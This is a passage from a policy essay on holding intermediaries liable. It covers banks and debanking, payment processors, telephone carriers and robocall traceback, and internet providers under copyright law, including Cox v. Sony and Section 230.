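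Officials who investigated disagreed about intent. A staff report from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2014) accused the department of making bankers "act as the moral arbiters and policemen of the commercial world". The committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (December 2014) found emails in which senior FDIC officials expressed personal hostility to payday lending and discussed making sure banks would "get the message" from the list.

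The Justice Department's internal watchdog cleared the department's lawyers of misconduct in July 2015. It concluded that neither the operation's design nor its initial implementation had focused specifically on internet payday lenders, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. But it also found that staff were "clearly pleased" by the effect on payday lenders, according to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Two months later the FDIC's inspector general called the agency's part in the operation limited and inconsequential. The inspector general also found that some officials had acted against FDIC policy on payday lending, and that the list had created a perception that the FDIC disapproved of the types of business on it.

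These findings are more compatible than the political argument suggests. The department had good reason to pursue banks like Commerce West, and the wider closures could have happened without the department planning them. Officials who welcomed those closures then had little reason to correct the banks' impression, which is a mild form of drift.

The FDIC dropped the list and in January 2015 told banks to judge customers one by one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2017) reports that the Justice Department ended the operation in a letter dated August 16, 2017, six days after Republican committee chairs asked for action. The FDIC later settled lawsuits from payday lenders and promised to train its examiners further and stop making informal, unwritten suggestions to banks.

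### Counting the closures

Customers' complaints are the easiest evidence to find. The CFPB received 8,361 detailed complaints about closed accounts between 2012 and August 2025. *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports a Reuters review which found that only 35 of them used the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". This is weak evidence against the claim that banks close many accounts over politics, because customers can't complain about a motive the bank never disclosed. Hundreds of customers told the CFPB they had received little or no explanation, according to an analysis by the Senate Banking Committee.

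Complaints also don't show how many accounts banks closed. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* reports that closures rose as anti-money-laundering enforcement increased. This is what we would expect if banks were over-complying, but other things changed too. Many customers said they waited 30 to 60 days to get their money back.

The evidence is thinner still for sex workers, who are among the people most likely to lose service. During Operation Choke Point, some reported that banks had closed accounts they had held for years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) later examined the nine largest national banks, which it supervises. OCC (2025) reported in preliminary findings that parts of some of these banks refused certain services to adult businesses or required extra approval. Neither source gives the number of workers affected.

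Remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings abroad, are largely missing from the complaint figures because the CFPB collects complaints from consumers. If a remittance firm loses its bank, its customers may pay more to send money without knowing why. Along parts of the Mexican border, FinCEN also makes these firms report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, a tenth of the usual threshold, though it narrowed the area in September 2026. Congress has told regulators to weigh access for people without good banking services against the risk of crime, but nobody has published a count of the remittance firms that banks have dropped.

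### The order against "debanking"

In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to stop banks from refusing customers over politics, religion or lawful business. The OCC then began considering such refusals when deciding banks' licence applications and rating their service to local communities. The OCC and the FDIC also adopted a rule that removes "reputation risk", the risk of bad publicity, from bank supervision. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, examiners may no longer encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's views or lawful but unpopular business.

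The OCC's fuller report, in October 2026, found that all nine banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to deny or limit service on these grounds. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), the agency reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the result "irrefutable evidence" that banks had discriminated. But a policy that may have led to refusals is weaker evidence than a count of refusals. Many of the restrictions also concerned loans for coal mines or Arctic drilling, for which the banks often cited climate commitments or bad publicity. A mine that can't borrow has a different problem from a sex worker who can't keep a current account, and fear of a money-laundering penalty does little to explain why banks won't lend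 to the mine.

Government pressure could still cause other refusals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued in January 2026 that such pressure causes more account closures than banks' own prejudices do. *Political Debanking*, a law article, traces closures over customers' politics to Operation Choke Point and the idea of reputation risk.

The new rule removes one kind of official pressure but leaves the money-laundering penalties in place. It may therefore help a gun shop, which banks avoid because it is unpopular, more than a remittance firm, whose transactions are expensive to check. Commenting on Trump's own lawsuit against Capital One over closed accounts, Bracewell lawyer Seth DuCharme (2026) said he expects banks will "always" lean toward "conservative compliance", because few customers are worth a government investigation.

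The order also means that a bank may be punished for dropping a lawful customer, as well as for keeping a suspicious one. The CFPB moved against the nine banks the day the OCC published its report or soon after, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). The threat of punishment for dropping customers could correct the one-sided incentive that produces over-compliance, but it focuses on politically prominent trades, and officials have not published figures showing that fewer lawful customers now lose their accounts.

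### The FTC moves upstream

While bank regulators were telling banks not to refuse whole industries, the FTC was putting more pressure on payment firms. In *Prepared Remarks for George Mason University Antonin Scalia Law School*, Mufarrige (2026), who leads the agency's consumer protection bureau, named taking fraud work "upstream" as one of three priorities for the bureau. He argued that this is efficient because a processor that ignores warning signs probably serves more than one dishonest merchant.

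One of his examples is Paddle, which sells other companies' products under its own name. The FTC alleged that Paddle had helped foreign scammers charge Americans for fake technical support. When customers complained, Paddle typically replied that it only processed the payments. In 2025 it settled for $5 million in refunds and agreed to screen its clients more carefully, stop accepting certain high-risk merchants and report its clients' transactions to the processors above it. The reporting should make it easier to see which merchant is behind a charge.

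The other is Cliq, formerly CardFlex, which the FTC sued in 2014 over a scam that took more than $275 million. A 2015 order required it to screen risky merchants. In January 2026 the FTC asked a court to hold Cliq in contempt, alleging that since at least 2020 it had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on the card networks' high-risk list. If the allegation is true, merchants that more careful firms would reject could still find a processor, as Kraakman warned they might. The case also suggests that a settlement with an intermediary prevents little fraud unless someone keeps checking that the intermediary complies.

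The FTC follows the same logic as Operation Choke Point but uses a better method. It names the firm, publishes its allegations and must defend them in court if the firm contests them. It has not circulated a list of suspect trades to every processor. Even so, Paddle's ban on certain merchants will exclude any honest ones in the same categories, and Mufarrige does not estimate how many there are.

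### Reporting instead of liability

A duty to report could, in theory, avoid much of this damage, because a firm could pass on its suspicions and keep the customer. Gadinis and Mangels (2016) propose extending the banks' reporting model to the professionals who handle share sales and other securities business. A lawyer or investment bank that suspected a client of wrongdoing would have to tell a regulator. After reporting, it would be immune from liability arising out of the information, as long as it kept acting in good faith. The existing rules would still apply to firms that stayed silent.

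Arlen identified the problem that a firm can escape liability by not looking. This would be harder to do because suspicion alone would trigger the duty. The firm would also have to report early, before it had invested months in the deal, and the regulator could combine its report with others.

Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, applies the proposed immunity to an investment bank that reports a suspected fraud and then helps to sell the company's shares. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the bank must still investigate thoroughly to avoid liability to investors, and it may even be worse off because its report proves it saw a warning sign. If courts read the immunity broadly, the bank can report its suspicion and stop investigating. Tuch doubts that lawmakers can easily set the immunity between these extremes, but he still supports the proposal.

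Ordinary bank customers face the same difficulty. A bank that has reported the importer but can still be penalized has good reason to close the account. Broad immunity would allow the bank to keep serving the importer, who may be innocent, and investigators could follow the money if he isn't. But it would also give the bank less reason to look further. A workable compromise might protect a bank from penalties for the payments it reported, as long as it continued its normal checks, and require the authorities to say when they wanted an account closed.

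Tuch would also encourage gatekeepers to share information with one another, since a fraud may be visible only when they combine what they know. A 2001 law already lets banks do this. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 of last year's suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent, mentioned such sharing.

Reports from banks do lead investigators to some wrongdoers, but investigators seem to use them mostly to learn more about people they already suspect. They can also ask banks directly about named suspects, which doesn't require a bank to guess which of its other customers might be criminals. In fiscal year 2025 they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspected launderers and terrorists, and financial institutions found 64,259 matches. FinCEN doesn't say how many of these led to a conviction.

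Supporters of mass reporting can fairly answer that nobody knows in advance which report will matter, and that agencies searched the database more than 63 million times in the year. The dispute is whether a much smaller database would serve the agencies nearly as well. FinCEN could test this by suspending the routine marijuana reports in a few states and checking whether investigators there opened fewer cases or recovered less money.

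## Robocalls: does pressure on telephone carriers lead back to the callers?

American regulators first tried to stop illegal robocalls by fining the people who made them, but the fines were enormous and hardly anyone paid. Congress and the FCC have since built a system that works mainly through the carriers. Each carrier knows which company passed it a call, so pressure on carriers could also help investigators find the caller.

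A robocall plays a recorded or artificial voice. Schools and pharmacies make lawful ones, but sales robocalls are generally illegal unless the recipient has agreed to them.

### Fines that callers did not pay

From 2015 to 2019, the FCC imposed $208.4 million in fines for illegal robocalls and telemarketing, and the government collected $6,790 of that. The figures come from records that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2019, according to its story as republished by Fox News. None of the money collected came from the more than $200 million in robocall fines imposed under Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman at the time, according to Kelley Drye's *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues*.

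Collection has barely improved. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025), an annual report to Congress, records that neither the agency nor the Justice Department collected any robocall penalties in 2024. The report lists ten unpaid fines that the FCC has referred to the department since 2018, most recently Steve Kramer's for the New Hampshire calls. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) found that the department had actively pursued two of the first nine. The department often couldn't find the people who had been fined or had more important cases.

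The research service also lists $9.9 million that the department "recovered" in 2024 from an Idaho man who had made thousands of spoofed calls, which display a false number. The FCC's figure for that year is zero, which suggests the department had won a judgment but not yet received the money.

The FTC has done better with its Do Not Call registry, a list of people who don't want sales calls. The agency has collected nearly $400 million from violators since the registry began in 2003, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). These violators can include ordinary businesses with assets to lose, whereas a robocaller may have little more than a laptop and a rented server.

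Robocalling is also cheap. Wholesale calls to American mobile phones cost less than a cent a minute, and some carriers bill in six-second units. At half a cent a minute, a million six-second calls cost $500. Many illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from abroad, where American fines are hard to enforce.

### What Congress built in 2019

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, gave the FCC four years to bring a case over spoofing or deliberate robocalling and let it fine robocallers without warning them first. But the Act mainly affected carriers, which now have to sign calls, register with the FCC and help trace suspicious traffic.

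The signing system is called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier that puts a call on the network attaches an encrypted record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The recipient's carrier decrypts the record, checks it and uses the grade in deciding whether to deliver the call, label it as spam or block it. There are three grades, known as attestation levels:

- **A (full):** the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number.
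- **B (partial):** the carrier knows its customer but hasn't verified the number.
- **C (gateway):** the carrier doesn't know who started the call, which is usual for calls from abroad.

The grades are only as reliable as the carriers that assign them. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) cites an estimate from Numeracle, a caller-identity company, that 48 percent of illegal calls carry an A. The Congressional Research Service says about 45 percent of all call traffic is fully signed. If the two figures count calls in the same way, an A is almost no help in telling legal calls from illegal ones. Smaller carriers appear to be the main problem. In data from Transaction Network Services, another company in the business, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8 percent of their calls from invalid numbers, compared with 57 percent for other carriers.

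A false A-level attestation can still help investigators, because it identifies the carrier that vouched for the call. But the system works only on internet-based networks, so calls that cross older equipment can lose this evidence.

The second part of the system is the Robocall Mitigation Database, which the FCC opened in 2021. Every carrier must file a description of what it does to prevent illegal calls, and other carriers may not accept traffic directly from an unlisted company. A small calling company may be easy to replace, but it can't reach American phones for long without help from a listed carrier. The database therefore turns thousands of competing carriers into a chokepoint.

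Calls from abroad enter the American network through gateway carriers, the American companies that receive calls directly from foreign ones. Gateway carriers have had to sign calls since June 2023, and they must also register in the database and check who sends them traffic. The FCC has proposed a $4.5 million fine against one of them, Voxbeam. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, Voxbeam allegedly accepted 60,873 calls in three days from Axfone, a foreign company that had never been in the database. Many of the calls appeared to display the numbers of large American banks. Voxbeam had also certified that it wasn't a gateway carrier, which shows how much the database depends on carriers describing themselves honestly.

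### Following a call back to its source

The Industry Traceback Group, which a telephone trade association set up in 2015, traces robocalls. Suppose a man in Ohio gets a voicemail from someone pretending to be his bank, and his voicemail app sends the recording to the group.

1. The group asks the man's mobile carrier who handed it the call. The carrier finds the call in its records and names a wholesale carrier.
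2. The wholesaler checks its own records and names a second wholesaler.
3. The second wholesaler names a small internet-calling company.
4. That company finds that the call came from one of its own customers. It must investigate and, if the calls were illegal, stop them, perhaps by closing the account.
5. The group can refer the case to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general, any of whom can pursue the customer.

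Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each carrier that had handled a call. Since January 2024, carriers have had to answer the Industry Traceback Group within 24 hours. The group reports that the average trace took 4.9 steps in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2023.

A single carrier can end the search by not responding. On May 1, 2026, employees of a company called Blue-Grace received three calls that displayed the company's own toll-free number. The carrier serving that number confirmed that the calls hadn't come from its network. According to an FCC letter, the group then traced all three upstream to a provider called GUGUcompany. GUGUcompany didn't respond, so the FCC could pursue that provider but not the caller.

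A trace is more likely to fail when the call passed through many carriers. If a trace needs answers from five carriers and each has a 90 percent chance of answering, it will succeed 59 percent of the time. If each has a 98 percent chance, it will succeed 90 percent of the time. In 2024, 77 of the 714 carriers that came up in traces failed to respond, though they may have received only a small share of the requests.

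Traces can also end at a foreign company that American regulators can't compel to answer. About half of traces did in 2020, and the share has since fallen, according to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*. Even a complete trace may produce only a false name and an untraceable payment.

### A route to the caller or a substitute for him

A chokepoint is a route to the primary wrongdoer when pressure on the intermediary produces evidence that investigators use against the wrongdoer. If enforcement ends with the intermediary, the chokepoint is a substitute for reaching the wrongdoer.

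Suppose two carriers each close a scammer's account after a traceback. One has a copy of his passport and the internet address he called from, while the other has only a free email address and a record of a cryptocurrency payment. Both stop his calls that afternoon, but only the first can tell investigators whom to look for. He can return to the second and open another account under a new name.

In the published results, pressure on carriers mostly substitutes for legal action against callers. The group began 3,606 robocall traces in 2024, and 69 percent of completed traces ended with a carrier warning or cutting off the caller, down from 84 percent in 2023. The FCC's report doesn't include the number of those callers who were later fined or prosecuted. Its main example of how the agency uses traces is citing them as evidence in warnings to carriers. It describes five such warnings in 2024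 and an order to 2,411 carriers to correct their database filings or explain why they should stay listed. The FCC fined one robocaller, Kramer, that year.

Other agencies also use the traces, even if the pattern looks like drift. The group received 330 subpoenas and similar demands in 2024, up from 198 the year before, which suggests that investigators increasingly want carriers' information. The FCC also worked with the Justice Department that year on eight matters involving callers who impersonated banks, charities, police and others. And the carrier is sometimes part of the caller's own operation, in which case cutting it off directly affects the wrongdoer. Of the ten referrals for unpaid fines, one includes six firms with "Telecom" in their names and another includes one such firm.

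Better customer records would make it easier to trace callers through their carriers. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (April 2026) asked for comments on requiring carriers to collect every new or renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and another telephone number. High-volume customers would also have to state the purpose of their calls and, where relevant, the internet address they would call from. Carriers would check these details against documents and keep them for four years after the customer left.

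The four years match the time the FCC has to bring a case over spoofing or a deliberate robocall violation. If a carrier deleted its records after one year, a caller could remain liable for three more years with no evidence of who he was.

Even good records may go unused. The FCC had already identified the callers in all ten referrals. A verified address would help when the Justice Department can't find someone, but it wouldn't make the case a higher priority or give the caller money to pay. A chokepoint can lead to the wrongdoer only if someone keeps good records, and even then the effect on him depends on prosecutors' time and his assets.

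### Removing carriers

The FCC has become much more willing to cut carriers off. In August 2025 it removed 185 carriers from the database, each of which had appeared in at least one traceback, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. On November 13, 2026, it barred eight companies that had ignored several traceback requests and gave other carriers two days to stop accepting their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

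Cases about the calls themselves take longer. In September 2025, the FCC warned a carrier called Belthrough about calls impersonating internet companies and banks. Belthrough never gave a meaningful response and kept sending suspect calls, but the FCC didn't issue its final order until March 2026, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026).

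Illegal calls are concentrated in a few carriers. ZipDX, a company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers handled 80 percent of the illegal calls it examined. But the research on spam showed that concentration isn't enough for enforcement to work if a seller can quickly replace what it loses. Opening a small internet-calling company takes little money, and 275 of the 714 carriers that the traceback group identified in 2024 were new to it.

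The database has since gained more entries than the FCC removed in 2025. A month after the removals it listed 9,242 companies, according to a consumer group's count in The Independent. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) shows that it contained more than 11,000 filings by July 2026. Some of the new entries may belong to mobile resellers, which the agency reminded in February of their duty to file. But the FCC is also worried about removed companies coming back, and in July it proposed new measures to keep them out.

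### What happened to the calls

YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received 30.5 billion robocalls in 2017 and 47.8 billion in 2018. AARP reports a 92 percent increase over two years, which puts 2019 at about 58.5 billion. Since 2021 the annual total has stayed between roughly 50 and 55 billion. These figures include lawful calls. The table also shows complaints to the FCC, and one complaint can count in both complaint columns.

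| Year | Robocalls (billions) | Complaints about robocalls and junk faxes | Complaints about spoofed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 to 55 | 46,189 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 50 to 55 | 39,436 | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 55.1 | 31,042 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 52.8 | 33,137 | 29,180 |

Complaints about spoofing fell by almost half, much more than complaints about robocalls, while the number of calls hardly changed. We would expect this if signing made it harder to fake a number but callers could obtain real ones. People may also have grown tired of complaining. The total for 2025 was 52.5 billion calls, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Call volume in January 2026 was 18 percent lower than in the previous January, which could be an early effect of the August removals, but one month is weak evidence.

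The FTC believes that pressure on intermediaries has worked. It receives far fewer complaints about illegal robocalls than it did at the 2017 peak, and it partly credits its cases against internet-calling companies and the firms that supply dialling software. It has no estimate of how many complaints it would have received without those cases.

Some of the harm seems to have moved to text messages. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover texts, and there is no equivalent of the carrier database for text senders. Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and those scammers most often made contact by automated text. Texting might have grown even without pressure on voice carriers, but counting only robocalls would miss scammers who switched to texts.

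### The carriers' objections

The FCC's 2026 proposals would replace a general duty with detailed instructions. Carriers must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep illegal callers off their networks, but they can choose which ones. In May the agency proposed minimum checks for carriers to run on the other carriers that send them traffic, and it also wants to define when a call qualifies for an A-level attestation. Another proposal would limit the resale of phone numbers to a single level, according to PolicyRisk's *FCC Cracks Down on Robocall Enablers with Number Tracking Rules*.

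Industry groups asked for flexibility, or for guidance that would protect carriers that followed it. The FCC replied in May that flexibility had failed, because some carriers put revenue ahead of even basic checks and others didn't take the duty seriously. It also argued that detailed checks on other carriers are practical because there are only about 11,000 carriers, compared with 471 million retail telephone connections. ZipDX's figures support the FCC, since business partners should easily notice carriers that handle so many illegal calls.

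The Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group, wanted the FCC to let carriers rely on identity checks that another company had already done. The FCC declined for the time being, saying this could create a loophole and be as hard for carriers as doing the checks themselves. The loophole concern is persuasive, because a caller's identity often gets lost when one company resells another's service. The concern about difficulty is less persuasive, since carriers are unlikely to ask for an option that saves them no work.

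Small carriers worry about the expense of customer checks. The FCC has asked whether they should have more time and whether the strictest checks should apply only to riskier customers. It has also proposed a starting fine of $2,500 for every illegal call that a carrier lets through by failing to know its customer. At that rate, Lingo's 3,978 calls would have cost it almost $10 million instead of the $1 million it paid. A shell company could ignore such a fine, but an established carrier might turn away lawful call centres to avoid it. The FCC has asked whether to create a safe harbour for carriers that complete the checks.

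Carriers also wanted a chance to correct mistakes in their database filings before paying a fine, while state attorneys general wanted tougher penalties. According to CyberGuy's *FCC cracks down on robocall reporting violations*, the FCC refused to treat false filings as harmless paperwork errors but set fines below the legal maximum. A carrier that thinks the traceback group has wrongly identified a call as suspicious can submit evidence to dispute the trace.

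Privacy is a harder problem, because the identity rule could cover everyone who buys a phone plan. The FCC has asked whether to reject post office boxes and shared addresses, which could exclude some people without a fixed home. It has also asked whether the records could help investigate drug dealing, human trafficking, espionage and foreign influence operations. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 19 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, to prevent both scam calls and spying. Some of these uses of the records may be justified, but keeping an identity record for every telephone customer is a much larger intrusion than the robocall problem requires. Limiting the strictest checks to customers who call in bulk would cover most robocallers, if carriers also watched for people buying prepaid SIM cards by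 the hundred.

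## Online content: what must an intermediary know or intend before it is liable?

Congress and the FCC require telephone carriers to help trace and stop illegal calls. American law places no comparable general duty on companies that carry or host online content, so courts have had to decide how much an intermediary must know about a user's wrongdoing, or intend it, before it is liable. The longest-running dispute over this question concerns music piracy.

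### From file-sharers to internet providers

Record companies first sued the firms behind file-sharing software. A court order closed Napster in 2001, and the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005, but listeners moved to other programs. According to TorrentFreak's *Billion Dollar Music Piracy Lawsuit Against Optimum is Over, Permanently*, the industry won most of these cases but found that they did not reduce piracy enough.

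In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) began suing listeners. It could see only the internet address of each connection, so it needed internet providers to supply names. That December an appeals court ruled that the RIAA could not use a quick form of subpoena to get names from Verizon. After that, it had to sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a judge for permission to identify him. By the end of 2008 it had opened proceedings against about 35,000 people, most of whom settled for a few thousand dollars.

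At first the suits seemed to deter others. The Pew Internet Project found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent that winter, though some may have just stopped admitting it. But the risk to any one person was small. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, 7,000 cases a year would reach about one in 2,900. Large awards couldn't make up for this, because most listeners couldn't pay them. Courts ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman, to pay $222,000 for 24 songs, and she said she had no way to pay. The RIAA announced in December 2008 that it would stop bringing such suits.

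Copyright owners already had another tool. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gives websites that host users' files a safe harbour if they follow a procedure called notice and takedown:

1. The copyright owner tells the host which work someone has copied and where the copy is.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user.
3. The user can object by sending a counter-notice, which must include a name, an address and consent to a lawsuit.
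4. The host restores the copy after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

A host risks losing its legal protection only if it leaves material up, so it has little reason to question a notice. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests, almost all of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2 percent of the sample, the material was plainly not the work that the sender claimed to own. Across all 108 million requests, that would be about 4.5 million mistakes. Another 28.4 percent were questionable but not clearly mistaken, for example because the use might have been fair.

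A company that only connects people to the internet has no content to take down, but to qualify for the safe harbour it must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Several large providers also sent warnings to subscribers under a voluntary scheme, which ended in January 2017. Over the next seven years, record companies sued several providers for failing to disconnect people. Music Business Worldwide's *Internet service provider Altice settles $1bn copyright infringement lawsuit with music companies* lists Cox, Grande, Bright House and Verizon as well as Altice. The providers had billing records and money that individual listeners lacked.

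### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications sells internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other record companies hired MarkMonitor to detect illegal copying and trace it to internet addresses. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox could match each address to an account but couldn't tell who had used the connection.

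Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, then suspended service until the subscriber responded, and considered permanent disconnection after 13 notices. In the period, it disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also had messages in which Cox employees said they would rather protect subscription revenue than act on the notices. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement that notices identified. If both sides were right, Cox disconnected few people partly because milder measures usually worked, but it still kept some customers it had strong reason to think would infringe again.

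Cox couldn't use the safe harbour because a court had ruled in an earlier case that it hadn't properly carried out its disconnection policy. In 2019 a jury found it liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work. The jury accepted two theories of liability. A company is vicariously liable if it could have supervised the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, and contributorily liable if it helped the infringement happen.

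In 2024 the federal appeals court threw out the vicarious claim because Cox had not received a direct financial benefit from the piracy. It upheld the contributory claim on the ground that Cox kept serving people it knew were infringing, and ordered a new trial on damages.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent in only two ways. The first is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, as Grokster did by promoting its software as a tool for copying. The second is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself had benefited from this rule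 in 1984, when the Court refused to hold it liable for selling video recorders that people could use to copy television programmes. Cox met neither condition, because it had not encouraged piracy and internet access has many lawful uses.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected a test appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Under that test, a party was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it.

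Sony argued that this reading made the safe harbour pointless, because Congress would have had no reason to protect providers that disconnect repeat infringers if providers that keep serving them face no liability. Thomas replied that the DMCA only creates defences, and that under the Act courts may not count a provider's failure to qualify against the provider.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability far too narrowly. She would also have allowed claims for aiding and abetting, which courts recognise in most areas of law. Such claims require intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. If someone hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, the law treats him as intending the shooting even if he didn't want it.

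Sotomayor thought Cox's knowledge wasn't specific enough. Cox could learn from a notice that somebody had used a household's connection to copy a song, but not whether it was the subscriber, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of its customers were universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers with thousands of users. She relied on two recent decisions. In 2023 the Court refused to hold Twitter and other platforms liable for an attack by ISIS, whose supporters used them. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim against American gunmakers, partly because Mexico hadn't shown that they knew which dealers were supplying drug cartels.

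Her criticism of the new rule is persuasive. Under it, a provider could safely connect a customer who says that a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect. Companies that encourage piracy or build a service for it can still be liable, but they are unlikely to qualify for the safe harbour, which requires a sincere policy against piracy. Thomas explains in reply why the statute doesn't create liability, but not what Congress thought it was protecting providers from.

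But her own test gives providers an incentive not to investigate their users, because the more a provider learns about them, the easier it is to sue. Arlen identified the same incentive in firms liable for their employees' crimes.

### What each standard leads a provider to do

An invented example shows why the choice of standard matters. A video site hosts a million uploads, 1,000 of which are unlawful. Each upload is worth 10 cents to the site, and it would owe $1,000 for each unlawful video it is liable for. Copyright owners send notices about 1,000 videos, but 100 of the notices are wrong.

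Suppose a site receives notices about 1,000 videos. If liability requires intent, the site can ignore them all. If it becomes liable once a notice gives it knowledge, it will remove every video, because removal costs it $100, while checking the notices at $5 each would cost $5,000 and save lawful videos worth only $10 to the site.

Under a strict duty, the site pays for every unlawful video, whether or not anyone has complained. Those payments would total $1 million, ten times what the uploads earn, so the site must screen videos or close. Suppose it installs a filter that catches 95 percent of unlawful videos and wrongly blocks 1 percent of lawful ones.

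| Standard | Unlawful videos still online | Lawful videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Up to 1,000 | 0 |
| Knowledge after notice | 100 | 100 |
| Strict duty, with a filter | 50 | 9,990 |

The filter removes 50 more unlawful videos than the notices do but blocks 9,890 more lawful ones. A more accurate filter would do better, but even a small error rate blocks many lawful videos when nearly all the material is lawful. YouTube's automated copyright system made more than 700 million claims in the first half of 2021. Users disputed fewer than 1 percent of them and won about 60 percent of those disputes, or roughly 2.2 million mistaken claims. The true number is probably higher, since many people don't bother to object.

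Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects intermediaries even more than the intent standard does. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts, usually even when the service knows the post is unlawful. It doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes. Congress was reacting to a 1995 ruling that exposed the online service Prodigy to a libel claim partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. That ruling gave other services a reason to stop moderating.

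Kenneth Zeran's case shows how this protection can hurt a victim. In 1995 someone posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's telephone number. At the worst point he received a call about every two minutes, and many of the calls were threatening. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that he couldn't sue the company even though he had told it about the posts. The court reasoned that liability after notice would lead services to delete anything that drew a complaint. The takedown studies support that prediction, but Zeran was left with nobody to sue. He said that America Online's poor records had made it impossible to identify who wrote the posts. A duty to keep records that identify users, with a judge deciding when to release them, would have helped him without making the company liable for the posts.

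The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, uses the knowledge standard but tries to limit wrongful removals. A host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly. A notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must give the user reasons for a removal, and larger platforms must hear appeals and stop processing notices from people who often send baseless ones. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, although its decisions don't bind the platform. A host can search for illegal content voluntarily without losing its protection, so it has less reason to avoid looking. These safeguards answer several complaints about the American takedown system, but it is still safer for a platform to remove a doubtful post than to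 leave it up.

### FOSTA and the websites that moved abroad

In April 2018 Congress narrowed Section 230 with a law known as FOSTA, aimed at websites that carried advertisements for sex trafficking. The law allowed more claims against such sites and made it a federal crime to run a site with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the vote in Congress, saying it couldn't "take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services". The crime required intent, which the video-site example suggests should have limited over-compliance. But a demanding standard protects lawful customers only if companies can tell in advance what it means, and nobody yet knew how broadly courts would read "promote or facilitate". The penalty could be ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. In 2023, five years after the personals closed,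 an appeals court ruled that "promote or facilitate" covers only aiding and abetting.

Prosecutors hardly used the new crime. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking: Online Platforms and Federal Prosecutions* (2021) that the Justice Department had brought one case under it by March 2021. No victim had yet won damages under it. Prosecutors told the GAO that they had succeeded with older charges, such as racketeering and money laundering. Between 2014 and 2020, the department had brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such platforms. The FBI seized the best-known target, Backpage, and took it offline five days before the president signed FOSTA. The authorities could therefore already act against site operators whom they believed to be responsible.

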